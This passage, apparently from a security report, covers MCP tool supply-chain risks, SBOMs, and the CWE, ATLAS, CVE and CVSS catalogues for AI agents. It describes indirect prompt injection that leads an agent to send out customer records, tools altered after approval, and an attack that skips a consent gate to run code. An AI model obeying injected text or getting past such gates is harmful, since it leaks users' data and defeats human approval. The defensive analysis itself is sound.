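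The July revision does not solve this. Clients now receive change notices only if they subscribe, and they may reuse a stored list of tools for a period the server suggests. Reusing the list can save time, but it does not prove that the tools behind it are unchanged.

Software from the security company Trail of Bits saves a tool's description at first use and checks later versions for unauthorised changes. This would have detected the switch in the WhatsApp example, but it would miss cases where a toolmaker or an intruder changed the code on a remote server without changing the description.

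Ordinary vendor review misses these changes mainly because it happens too rarely. A reviewer typically checks a supplier's certificates, policies and test reports before purchase and perhaps once a year afterwards, but a remote tool can change on any day. The reviewer may also never look at the tool's description because it resembles documentation, even though the model reads it and acts on it.

Reviewing vendors one at a time can also miss risks that arise when tools are combined. In a March 2026 blog post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers note that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, and that the risk depends on the whole session rather than on any single server. One tool might read customer records, another fetch web pages that strangers can edit, and a third send email. Each could pass its own review, yet together they would let a stranger hide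 an instruction in a web page that makes the agent email the records out. The post discusses a proposal to require a person's approval for any action that could leak data once the agent has read untrusted content.

### Official advice on third-party components

In the joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to verify that each outside component comes from a trusted source and is up to date before including it. The agencies also recommend keeping a registry of trusted components and writing tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language. If an agent behaves unexpectedly, its permissions should shrink automatically.

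The advice to stay up to date conflicts somewhat with the advice to allow only approved versions. Old versions may contain known flaws, but attackers can also use an update to deliver harmful code, as in the postmark-mcp case. A firm can follow both if the tool does not update itself and the firm tests each update quickly and approves it before the agent may use it.

NSA recommends supported server projects and the strictest available code review, because the MCP project has listed many popular servers as no longer maintained. For private data, it prefers a server that the organisation runs itself. The organisation then also controls updates, which it cannot do when the toolmaker hosts the tool. NSA also recommends keeping an inventory of every MCP agent and tool with its version, patch history and known problems.

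### What an SBOM lists

An SBOM is the machine-readable part of such an inventory. If someone announces a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs and find the affected products within minutes, provided the lists are accurate.

The joint guidance refers buyers to the "2025 Minimum Elements", a draft that CISA published for comment in August 2025. The current text is the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA and 17 partner organisations issued on 29 July 2026. It replaces the original US list from 2021.

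Under the 2026 text, an SBOM should give each component's name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, hash, the method used to compute the hash, and its relationship to other components. The SBOM should also state who made it, when and with what software, and include a digital signature. The hash and the signature are among the ten additions since 2021. If required information is left out, the SBOM's author should state whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld. Each new version of a product should have its own SBOM.

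CISA and its partners say that the text creates no new requirements, but they note that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

### What an SBOM omits for an AI product

The 2026 text applies to AI software but adds no elements specific to AI. It refers readers to a list of such elements that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published on 12 May. The list follows a concept paper, BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The group divides the elements into seven clusters: the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The list supplements an ordinary SBOM and is not mandatory.

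| Part of the product | CISA's 2026 elements | G7 elements for AI | What a buyer still needs to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, producer, version and hash, if the author has the file | Training methods, known limits and the models it came from | Does the provider change the model without telling customers? |
| Training data | No specific field | Source, collection method, sensitivity and licence | How does the supplier know this is accurate? |
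| Prompts | No specific field; authors may leave out files that are not code | No specific element | What standing instructions does the agent have, and who can change them? |
| Remote tools | The ordinary fields, although the hash may be unknown | Tools used, and connections to outside services | What can each tool do, and what does its description contain? |

The missing prompts matter because changing an agent's instructions can alter its behaviour as much as changing its code. A supplier could deliver an accurate SBOM that met both lists, then edit the agent's standing instructions the next day without having to update any required entry.

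Remote services pose a different problem because their software changes often. CISA and its partners acknowledge that a new SBOM for each change to cloud software could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. They suggest that suppliers could offer current snapshots through an automated interface, and leave further rules for later work.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also considered an element for how much an AI system may decide by itself, which would help a buyer judge the damage from a compromise, but left it out, partly because countries may address autonomy differently. An SBOM for the invoicing agent could therefore meet the G7 list without showing whether the agent may pay an invoice or only prepare the payment. The group warns that an SBOM for AI is not enough to improve security unless organisations connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

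### A sample inventory for the invoicing agent

Suppose the invoicing firm runs the toolmaker's software on its own servers and has recorded each approved component. On Monday, it makes the comparison below. The values are invented and the hashes shortened.

| Line | Approved entry | Found on Monday | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and producer | Invoice checker, from the toolmaker | Same | CISA |
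| Tool version | 1.4.0 | **1.4.1** | CISA |
| Tool hash | 5e07… | **c3b9…** | CISA |
| Relationship | The invoicing agent depends on it | Same | CISA |
| Model | Hosted by its developer; hash unknown | Same | CISA and G7 |
| Outside services | The toolmaker's service | **The toolmaker's service and an unknown address** | G7, for the declared services |
| Hash of the tool's description | 77d2… | Same | Neither |

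The version and hash lines show that the tool changed. If the attacker had kept the version number at 1.4.0, only the hash would have shown the change. Neither line proves that the update is malicious, because a legitimate update also changes the hash. The lines would have helped most if the firm had compared them with the approved SBOM before letting the new version run. A firm that automatically makes a new SBOM after each update but never compares it with the approved one would just have recorded 1.4.1 as the current version.

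The hash may also help the firm find out who altered the update. If the toolmaker's signed SBOM gives a different hash for version 1.4.1, someone probably replaced the file after the toolmaker built it. If the hashes match, the change probably happened earlier, inside the toolmaker's development process, but the firm could not tell whether an intruder or an employee made it.

The firm would find the unknown address in its network records, not in an SBOM, which lists only the connections its author knows about and declares. NSA recommends a filter that lets MCP systems contact only listed outside addresses, and such a filter could have stopped the copying. If the altered tool had instead returned text that made the agent hand over the records, the firm would have needed its log of tool results to see this.

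The inventory would be much less useful if the toolmaker hosted the tool. The firm would have no file to compute a hash from, and would know the version only if the toolmaker reported it. The hash of the tool's description could stay the same even if the toolmaker changed the tool's code. The firm would have to rely on limiting what the tool can receive and watching what it returns.

### Whether the protocol or its users should carry the burden

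The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) write that it cannot enforce its security principles "at the protocol level", and they ask developers to build in consent and access controls. The security company Ox disputes leaving this work to developers. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026) reports Ox's finding that the way MCP handles system commands could let attackers take over as many as 200,000 servers. Ox raised the issue repeatedly from November 2025 and argued that one change to the protocol could have reduced the risk in many products at once. Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected".

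Some reports also attribute to Anthropic the view that developers are responsible for checking inputs. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that this is Ox's account of Anthropic's position, and that Anthropic's only word on the record is "expected". The article also reports that the research led to more than ten CVE records rated high or critical, in products from several developers. This supports Ox's argument that many teams make the same mistake when each has to protect itself.

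NSA's sheet offers some support both to those who attribute MCP's security risks to implementation and to those who attribute them to the protocol. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* concludes that the agency places much of the risk in implementation, and most of NSA's recommendations are for the organisations that build or run MCP systems. But NSA also writes that the specification "falls short on key security and privacy protections", and it calls for changes starting with the protocol's design.

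Developers and operators have to handle some risks themselves, because a protocol cannot make a clerk read an approval message or prove that a remote server runs the code its owner describes. But the protocol could require a version and hash for each tool definition, or a new approval when the definition changes, and every compatible product would then have to support the same check. The maintainers can move duties into the protocol, as they did in the July revision, which requires clients to verify who issued an authorisation code.

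The July revision broke compatibility with some existing software. Many developers may have to adapt, since the maintainers report almost half a billion downloads a month of their main development kits. Older versions will remain in use for some time, so for now the invoicing firm has to record its tools' versions and descriptions itself.

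## Getting a new threat class into the official catalogues

Suppose an engineer at the invoicing firm wants a standard name for tools that change after a customer has approved them, so that auditors and suppliers can refer to the problem. Anyone may propose a name. Types of flaw go in CWE and attackers' techniques go in ATLAS, both run by the American non-profit MITRE. Prompt injection was added to CWE 20 months after it was first suggested. ATLAS now publishes updates every month.

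### Proposing a type of flaw to CWE

Individuals and organisations both submit through a form on the CWE website. For a new weakness, MITRE's *Contribute Weakness Content to CWE* requires contact details, a description, related weaknesses and references. The review that follows has 18 phases, which MITRE's *Guidelines for Content Submissions* groups into four stages:

1. The submitter gives a name, a short description, at least one reference and the existing entries that the new one resembles. The CWE Team, which maintains the list, checks the idea for known problems, discusses it with the submitter on GitHub, and accepts or rejects it.
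2. If the team accepts the idea, it asks for more than ten further fields, including consequences, possible defences and examples of faulty code.
3. The team assigns a number, converts the text to CWE's data format and agrees the credits with the submitter.
4. The entry appears in the next version of CWE.

MITRE asks submitters for several publicly reported vulnerabilities "where known", and for references that are free to read and don't sound like marketing. Submitters do not have to prove that anyone has been harmed, so an entry is good evidence that the team recognised a distinct mistake, but weak evidence that attackers often exploit it.

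Many proposals run into trouble because they describe an attack, when CWE needs the developer's mistake. The engineer's phrase, "a tool that turns malicious after approval", describes what the attacker does. The developer's mistake might be that the host never checks whether a tool's definition has changed before giving it to the model. The CWE team could still reply that an older entry is close enough, such as CWE-494, which covers downloading code without checking its integrity. Newly discovered weaknesses may also wait while someone researches them.

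The CWE Team decides on proposals, but those about AI also go to an AI Working Group, which discusses whether they are in scope and helps write the entries. Anyone may ask to join the group by email, according to MITRE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)*. MITRE promises three to four updates a year in *About CWE*. In 2026, it issued a correction in January but added new content only on 30 April and 28 October, so a proposal that just missed the April version had to wait six months.

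### How long prompt injection took

The fullest history of the entry is in the copy of *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* kept by CIRCL, a computer-incident response centre in Luxembourg.

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event | Days since the first suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2023 | First suggestion | – | 0 |
| 22 August 2023 | Second suggestion, from another contributor | 148 | 148 |
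| 21 June 2024 | Formal submission | 304 | 452 |
| 13 September 2024 | Working group's feedback | 84 | 536 |
| 19 November 2024 | CWE-1427 published in version 4.16 | 67 | 603 |
| 30 April 2026 | MITRE adds a view of AI weaknesses in version 4.20 | 527 | 1,130 |
| 28 October 2026 | Version 5.0 | 181 | 1,311 |

Three-quarters of the 603 days before publication had passed when Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian made the formal submission. The review then took 151 days. MITRE used parts of both earlier suggestions in the entry, but the January 2026 edition of *CWE-1427* credits neither, so a reader who relied on that edition would conclude that the whole process took five months.

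The reason for the 304-day gap is not clear from the dates. The topic was new and its usual name describes an attack, and MITRE lists both as reasons for delay. CWE also had little on generative AI at the time. Cisco, which owns a company on the working group's leadership committee, lists CWE-1426 among the first AI entries. That entry, which covers failing to check a model's output, came out only in July 2024.

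Developers could learn about prompt injection before MITRE gave it a number. MITRE's entry, CWE-1427, cites a page on prompt injection from the security group OWASP dated 16 October 2023, 400 days before the entry appeared.

### What CWE-1427 covers

MITRE's official name for the weakness is "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", and it lists "prompt injection" only as an alternative, attack-oriented term. A product has this weakness if it builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's instructions.

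This definition may be too narrow for many attacks on agents. MITRE advises that a different entry might be needed if the text came from a third party that the product should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. The running case, in which a tool returned text telling the agent to hand over records, would be an example. Filing it under CWE-1427 because that is "the number for prompt injection" might therefore be a mistake.

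MITRE and David C of the UK's NCSC also disagree about the remedy. MITRE places CWE-1427 under command injection, an older type of flaw, and rates cleaning user input as highly effective, which its guidelines define as "frequently successful in eliminating the weakness entirely". David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection.

MITRE's example supports David C. In it, a program prompts a model to explain the difference between two CWE numbers, and an attacker adds an instruction to write about parrots in the style of a pirate. The developer can stop this by accepting only input that looks like a CWE number. The invoicing agent can't use the same defence because a supplier's invoice may contain almost any text, and a malicious instruction in ordinary language has no special characters to remove. A buyer can cite CWE-1427 to name the flaw, but should not accept a supplier's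 input filter as proof that it is gone.

### The AI view and CWE 5.0

In April 2026 MITRE collected the weaknesses most relevant to AI into one list, numbered 1448 and called a view. MITRE's *CWE VIEW* contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in CWE. Only four are specific to AI:

- CWE-1039, on failing to detect or handle inputs altered to fool a recognition system
- CWE-1426, on unchecked output from generative AI
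- CWE-1427
- CWE-1434, on settings that make a model's output too unreliable.

The other 13 are familiar flaws, such as missing authorisation checks, that also often occur in AI products. MITRE notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from such ordinary weaknesses. It also acknowledges that common attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the underlying weaknesses. Nobody may classify a vulnerability as "1448", because the view only helps people find the right entry.

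Version 5.0 raised the total to 956 weaknesses. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), it also renamed "categories" as "groupings" and let entries refer to stages of AI development. CWE-1427, for example, now refers to training and prompting, although CIRCL's copy still lists it as "Incomplete". Some changes to the data format can break software that reads CWE, so MITRE released the same content in the old format as version 4.21. A firm that uses a CWE-based scanner should ask which version it reads.

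### How government documents adopt an entry

An agency adopts a class by citing it, as NSA did when it classified one MCP danger under four CWE types. This requires no vote or public consultation, and it does not make the catalogue entry binding.

In December 2025, CISA released the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* with the research institute through which MITRE manages CWE. The ranking depends on how often each weakness appears in vulnerability records and how severe those vulnerabilities are. A new class can't rise in the ranking until the people who write those records label vulnerabilities with its CWE number.

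CWE-1427 is only beginning to appear in vulnerability records. CIRCL listed 32 records citing it in early December 2026, two years after its publication. Amazon's record for its coding product Kiro Web cites both CWE-1427 and the older number for operating-system command injection, because an agent repeating crafted content could lead to an attacker's commands running in a customer's hosted development environment. Another record covers a flaw in the IBM i operating system that has nothing to do with language models. IBM describes an "unqualified library call", which suggests that someone meant CWE-427, a weakness in how programs search for files, and typed an extra digit. With so few records, one such error noticeably distorts the count.

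Citations from several bodies may also be less independent than they look. CISA funds CWE and promotes its Top 25, and MITRE cites two CISA papers in the AI view. MITRE also cites OWASP in CWE-1427, and the joint guidance refers readers to both OWASP and ATLAS. A reader who finds the same threat in four places should check whether any of them adds a new incident or test.

### Attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS

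ATLAS has grown mainly through work with companies. In October 2025, MITRE added 14 techniques and sub-techniques for attacking agents, adapted from a public list by Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. They cover several stages of an attack, including looking up which tools an agent has, taking passwords from its configuration files, and planting false information in its memory that keeps affecting its behaviour in later sessions.

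The technique closest to the running case is "exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation", in which an attacker gets the agent to send data out through one of the agent's tools, such as email. It would apply if the altered tool returned text that made the agent send the records, but not if the tool copied the records itself.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded research centre, then extended the catalogue through a project called Secure AI. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the phase ending in April added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 defences and over 20 case studies. These may include some of the 14 from October. The project also made it easier for outsiders to propose techniques and case studies, and moved ATLAS to monthly releases, so any figure for its size should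 come with a release date.

*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the centre studied OpenClaw, the platform later involved in the gym-booking incident. The team started with incidents, matched them to ATLAS techniques, mapped the sequence of each attack, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking a chokepoint may stop several attacks at once, so this approach is more useful for setting priorities than a list of everything an attacker could do.

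But the gym-booking incident six months later would fit poorly in ATLAS, because the catalogue describes what adversaries do and the incident had no adversary.

### How NIST and OWASP divide the same threats

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), sorts attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of its development or use, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The 2025 edition covers much more than agents. It includes attacks that matter very little for an invoicing agent, such as small changes to an image that make a self-driving car misread it. NIST's November 2026 draft on attacks against agents is closer to what the invoicing firm needs.

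OWASP keeps two top-ten lists of AI risks. The older one is for applications that use a language model. The other, for agentic applications, was launched in December 2025, according to the security company Tenable (2025). In *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s*, Utter (2026) explains that the first list is for securing the model layer and the second is for securing the layer where an agent carries out actions, and he recommends using both. He writes for A10 Networks, which sells AI security products, but the advice is reasonable for a firm whose agent can both read untrusted text and act on it.

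In the running case, the altered tool returns text that makes the agent hand over customer records. The table compares where this event would fall in each list.

| List | What it classifies | Who controls it | Where the event fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE | Mistakes in design or code | MITRE, with money from CISA | Perhaps CWE-1427, or another entry for untrusted sources |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques | MITRE, with contributions from companies | Prompt injection, then exfiltration through a tool |
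| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacks on machine learning | NIST, with outside co-authors | Indirect prompt injection, separate from attacks by the user |
| OWASP list for LLM applications | Main risks, in ranked order | OWASP's community | Prompt injection |
| OWASP list for agentic applications | Main risks of agents | OWASP's community | Agent goal hijack |

Most of these answers can be true at once, because a developer's mistake and an attacker's technique are parts of the same event. The lists do disagree over "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving an AI system too much power to act. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM list in September, and this risk moved from sixth place to third, according to *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026). In its AI view, MITRE treats the phrase as another name for CWE-250, which covers software that runs with more privileges than it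 needs.

The choice affects what a company fixes. CWE-250 leads it to cut the agent's permissions. OWASP's 2025 edition also counted excessive autonomy, where the agent takes important actions without anyone's approval. OWASP's broader class better describes the gym-booking incident, where the problem was the lack of a person's approval. MITRE's CWE-250 is easier to test for, since an auditor can compare the permissions an agent has with those it uses.

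### Who pays, and what Europe could use instead

According to MITRE's CWE website, CISA sponsors CWE, and a federally funded institute run by MITRE manages it. This arrangement has kept CWE free to use for 20 years, but it leaves the programme dependent on one government's budget.

SC Media's *New CVE working groups unveiled* describes a last-minute decision by CISA in April 2025 to fund CVE, the sister programme that numbers individual vulnerabilities, for another 11 months. The programme was still publishing records in December 2026, but its future design is under discussion. In August NIST asked for ideas on modernising its National Vulnerability Database, which builds on CVE records. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system.

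Europe has alternatives for numbering individual vulnerabilities but still takes the names of vulnerability types from MITRE. ENISA has run the European Vulnerability Database since 2025, and CIRCL leads a decentralised system called GCVE, which can issue identifiers without waiting for the American programme. Yet a GitLab record from October 2026 in the GCVE database classifies the flaw under MITRE's category CWE-1427.

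If American funding stopped, the existing names would remain available, because MITRE's terms let others copy the list into their own tools. Adding new entries would be harder, because somebody would have to decide whether each new threat should get a number, and two organisations might give the same threat different numbers.

### Naming early or waiting for evidence

CWE grew out of existing evidence. According to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, one of its predecessors sorted more than 1,500 observed vulnerabilities into about 290 types. Gathering evidence before creating a category is harder with a new technology, because nobody can count cases consistently until they have a label to file them under. Any product flaw of this kind recorded before November 2024 had to go under another number or none, so later researchers will have trouble finding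 it.

Admitting entries quickly also carries risks. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog found AI had invented 54 of 55 vulnerabilities posted from one GitHub repository. They still reached the US government's official database. A maintainer can withdraw individual vulnerabilities one by one, but a badly defined class would do more lasting harm because people would keep filing real cases under it, and those would need reclassifying later. MITRE does correct such errors, and it deprecated three weaknesses in version 5.0.

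The best compromise is to name a threat early and mark how strong the evidence is. ATLAS has moved toward this with a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. A buyer could require defences against the mature techniques and ask suppliers only to monitor the emerging ones. CWE has nothing as convenient, but its entries list observed examples. An entry with several examples from different products deserves more weight than one with none.

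### The influence of security vendors

Companies that sell security products have contributed to much of this work. Zenity's list became the basis of the first 14 agent techniques in ATLAS, and an employee of Praetorian submitted CWE-1427. Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco, is a member of the AI Working Group's leadership committee. Alie Fordyce, who co-wrote Cisco's post about the group, also co-wrote NIST's AI 100-2.

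Vendors may propose the threats their products can detect, then use the official label to sell those products. Zenity's announcement of its techniques ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. This does not prove that the techniques are wrong. Vendors investigate real attacks and test customers' systems, so they often see a problem first, and few other organisations would pay staff to write catalogue entries.

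The safeguards are uneven. CWE records who submitted each entry, reviews it in stages and discourages promotional references. ATLAS draws on more than security vendors. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 contributors, including banks and a hospital company that buy security products. These customers have less reason than vendors to exaggerate a threat, though they may care most about threats to large companies.

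A reader can also check whether an entry has evidence from outside the company that proposed it. CWE-1427 does, since it cites an academic paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, and MITRE lists four kinds of real products with the flaw. If an entry is supported only by its proposer's own blog, that is a reason to investigate further before spending money on a defence.

### Threats that the catalogues still miss

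The joint guidance warns that ATLAS may miss attacks unique to agents. That warning was already a little out of date in May 2026, because ATLAS had added its first agent techniques seven months earlier. OWASP had also published its separate list for agents by then. A company that ignored ATLAS because of the warning would have missed useful material.

The warning still holds for harm that arises without an attacker or from several agents interacting. In the agencies' example, a small flaw, not an attack, leads agents to keep replanning the same work. None of the four AI-specific weaknesses in MITRE's April view covers that kind of failure or a tool whose definition changes after approval.

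The invoicing firm therefore needs its own short list alongside the official ones. For each threat without an official number, it can write down the event, the mistake that allowed it and the control that would have stopped it. The engineer could put the changed tool at the top. Those notes would include much of what the CWE Team asks for if the firm later proposed it as a new entry.

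## Classifying a case and finding the deadline to fix it

The invoicing firm can use a weakness type to identify what kind of mistake it may be dealing with, but not to decide how soon to fix it. It also needs to know whether the flaw has a CVE record, how severe it is, whether attackers have used it, and whether CISA has listed it in the KEV catalogue. From 7 December 2026, civilian US federal agencies must work out their repair deadlines from some of these facts, but not from the severity score, which many companies use for this purpose.

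### Whether a product has a vulnerability

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It authorises software suppliers, researchers and others to assign CVE numbers. These numbering authorities must follow the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August.

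On Monday the firm has two candidates for a vulnerability number. The first is version 1.4.1, the toolmaker's altered update. An authority "MAY" treat a product that someone has modified to become malicious as a vulnerability, so the update could get a number but doesn't have to. The second is the firm's own agent, if it handed over the records because the tool returned text with instructions to do so. The firm could fix that without the toolmaker's help by requiring a person to approve such transfers. Flaws that developers can fix independently should have separate numbers, so this event could produce two numbers.

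If the tool itself copied the records, the agent probably doesn't need its own number. Removing the bad update from the agent doesn't count as a new vulnerability, and the firm's notice to customers should cite the toolmaker's number.

### Requesting a record and choosing a weakness type

If the toolmaker is a numbering authority, the firm should ask it for a number first, because the toolmaker usually has the right to assign it. If the flaw is already public and the toolmaker refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation in the programme decides whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, another authority must assign the number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. The rules set no such limit for flaws that are not yet public, so the firm should disable the tool without waiting for a number.

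A record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, link to a public source and state the type or cause of the flaw. Since August, an authority may leave the cause unspecified until it has enough information. The closest type for the altered update is probably CWE-506, embedded malicious code, which Snyk used for postmark-mcp. If the firm asks an AI model to choose the type, a person should check the answer. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University reported at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) that models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at picking its exact CWE number.

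CVE-2026-78379, published on 25 August 2026, shows how hard the choice can be. It concerns Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's collection of tools for AI agents. One of them, python_repl, has a consent gate that asks a person before running Python code. In versions before 0.8.5, an attacker could use a prompt to call python_repl through another tool, batch, with a setting that skipped the gate. The attacker could then run any Python code on the machine hosting the agent.

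Amazon filed this flaw under CWE-1427, the type for prompt injection. But a consent gate is ordinary code, which a developer can repair even if the model remains easy to mislead. A type for missing authorisation might have made the repair clearer.

### Working out a CVSS score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, maintains it and publishes a weight for each answer to its scoring questions. The table shows Amazon's version 3.1 answers for CVE-2026-78379, as reproduced by CIRCL, with FIRST's weights.

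| Question | Amazon's answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| From where can someone attack? | Over a network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | High complexity | 0.44 |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None | 0.85 |
| Must a user do something? | No | 0.85 |
| How badly does it harm confidentiality, integrity and availability? | High for all three | 0.56 each |

For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, as Amazon judged here, the calculation has three steps:

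1. Impact: 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.87
2. Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22
3. Total: 5.87 + 2.22 = 8.09, which rounds up to 8.1, or "high".

One judgement can change the result a lot. If Amazon had rated the attack's complexity as low, the weight would have been 0.77 instead of 0.44, and the score would have been 9.8, which is "critical".

Amazon also scored the flaw under version 4.0 and got 9.2, which is "critical" as well. It rated the complexity low in that version and recorded under a separate heading that the attack depends on certain conditions. A contract that requires repairs to "critical" vulnerabilities within a week would cover the flaw under version 4.0 but not under version 3.1, so the contract should name the version.

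Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the July forum that AI-written reports can inflate severity, especially when someone asks a model for a number directly. Models may score severity more accurately if they answer each CVSS question separately against its definition.

### What SSVC adds

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a few questions whose answers lead to an action. CISA publishes its answers to three of them: whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they gain.

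For CVE-2026-78379, CISA recorded no exploitation, "not automatable" and "total" technical impact. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines a vulnerability as "not automatable" if attackers cannot reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it. Technical impact is "total" if attackers gain full control of the software or can see all the information on the system.

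CISA recorded these answers 14 minutes after Amazon's record appeared, so the answer on exploitation is almost no evidence of what attackers did later. Anyone relying on it should check for an update. In the running case, the firm already knows that someone has used the altered tool, which is better evidence than an early "none" in a public record.

### The federal deadlines

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, is the directive that gives KEV listings their force. It requires civilian federal agencies to set deadlines based on four facts. CISA supplies three of these (KEV status, automation and technical impact), and the agency determines whether its own system is publicly exposed. According to FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, agencies had to update their policies by 7 August and must follow the deadlines from 7 December.

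The table condenses CERT/CC's full list of 16 combinations. "Check" means that the agency must also examine the system for signs that an attacker got in.

| KEV and exposure | Not automatable, partial impact | Not automatable, total impact | Automatable, partial impact | Automatable, total impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
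| Not listed, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Listed, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Listed, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

Under CISA's August answers, an agency has 14 days to fix CVE-2026-78379 on an exposed system and can wait for the next major upgrade on an unexposed one. If CISA listed the flaw in the KEV catalogue, the agency would have three days to fix and check the exposed system and 14 days to fix the unexposed one. The same deadlines would apply to the altered invoicing tool if it had a CVE record with the same answers. Monday's theft would not shorten the agency's deadline until CISA listed the tool in the catalogue. These deadlines are maximums, so the agency could still remove the tool that day.

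In May 2025, CISA listed CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow, an open-source program for building agents. The flaw let attackers run code on a server without logging in. The earlier directive gave agencies three weeks to fix it. Under the new table, an agency that still had an exposed, vulnerable copy would have three days and would also have to check it for an intrusion.

### Where the deadlines fit agents badly

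It is hard to decide whether an agent counts as exposed. CERT/CC defines an exposed system as one that untrusted people can access over a public network. The invoicing agent might run on an internal server that no outsider can reach, yet read invoices that strangers send by email. An agency could reasonably record the server as "not exposed" and leave a flaw until the next upgrade, even though an attacker could email text to the agent at any time. It is safer to treat an agent as exposed if it reads anything from outside. FedRAMP's rules come closer to this, because they depend on whether someone can probably reach the vulnerability itself over the internet.

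FedRAMP also requires cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. For an exposed and unlisted flaw with total impact, that assumption cuts the time to fix it from 14 days to three. The default is sensible now that attackers use agents to run intrusions. For CVE-2026-78379, CISA's "not automatable" rating would presumably count as evidence against automation.

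Agencies may also find that CISA's answers are missing, although CISA writes in the directive that it publishes them for every CVE number. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, counted SSVC assessments for only 45.8% of records in June. His employer, VulnCheck, sells assessments that fill this gap, so it benefits from drawing attention to it. But CIRCL's copy of an October record for MoviePilot, a program whose AI agent attackers could trick into running commands, does lack an assessment from CISA.

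The directive doesn't bind the invoicing firm, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or operate their systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. If the firm sells its agent as a FedRAMP-certified cloud service, it could also lose its certification. FedRAMP will revoke the certification of services that don't follow its new rules after a grace period ends on 7 March 2027.

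### Mistaking severity for risk

CVSS measures how bad a successful attack would be and how hard it is to carry out. The scores above don't account for how many attackers are trying, whether a particular company has exposed the product, or what the company keeps on it.

Two AI agent flaws with different severity scores can have the same deadline. CIRCL lists an October flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, that let a logged-in user insert text into an AI agent's instructions. It scored 7.3 under CVSS version 3.1, while Amazon's flaw scored 8.1. CISA gave the same three SSVC answers for both, so an agency with the same exposure to each has the same deadline for fixing them. A flaw with only partial impact can be more urgent than either. If it is listed, exposed and automatable, the agency has three days to fix it.

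*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends considering exploitation, exposure and the effect on the business. The directive covers only the first two. An internal server that holds customers' bank details gets the same deadline as one that holds no sensitive data if the answers to the directive's questions are the same for both. A private company that uses the directive's table should therefore shorten the deadlines for its most sensitive systems.

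### Cases that get no record

Numbering authorities do not normally issue a CVE record just because a model can be misled. OpenAI (2025), a numbering authority for its own products, excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules), false answers and similar behaviour from its policy. NVIDIA argues that giving a CVE number to an individual model is usually a mistake, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around it. NVIDIA has an interest in this view because it publishes models, but minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the programme, show that its AI working group also found most problems in applications. Buyers therefore cannot use CVE records to compare how easily two models are misled.

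A remote service that changes without a version number is a less clear case. Numbering authorities may not refuse a record solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. A record can give dates instead of versions, and the programme has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. But suppliers often have little reason to issue a number. OpenAI generally assigns none to "server-side issues", where customers usually have nothing to install. Under the programme's rules, however, an authority should assign a number if other parties need to act or assess their own risk. If the toolmaker hosted the invoicing tool, the firm could argue for a number on those grounds, since it has to find out which customers' records leaked.

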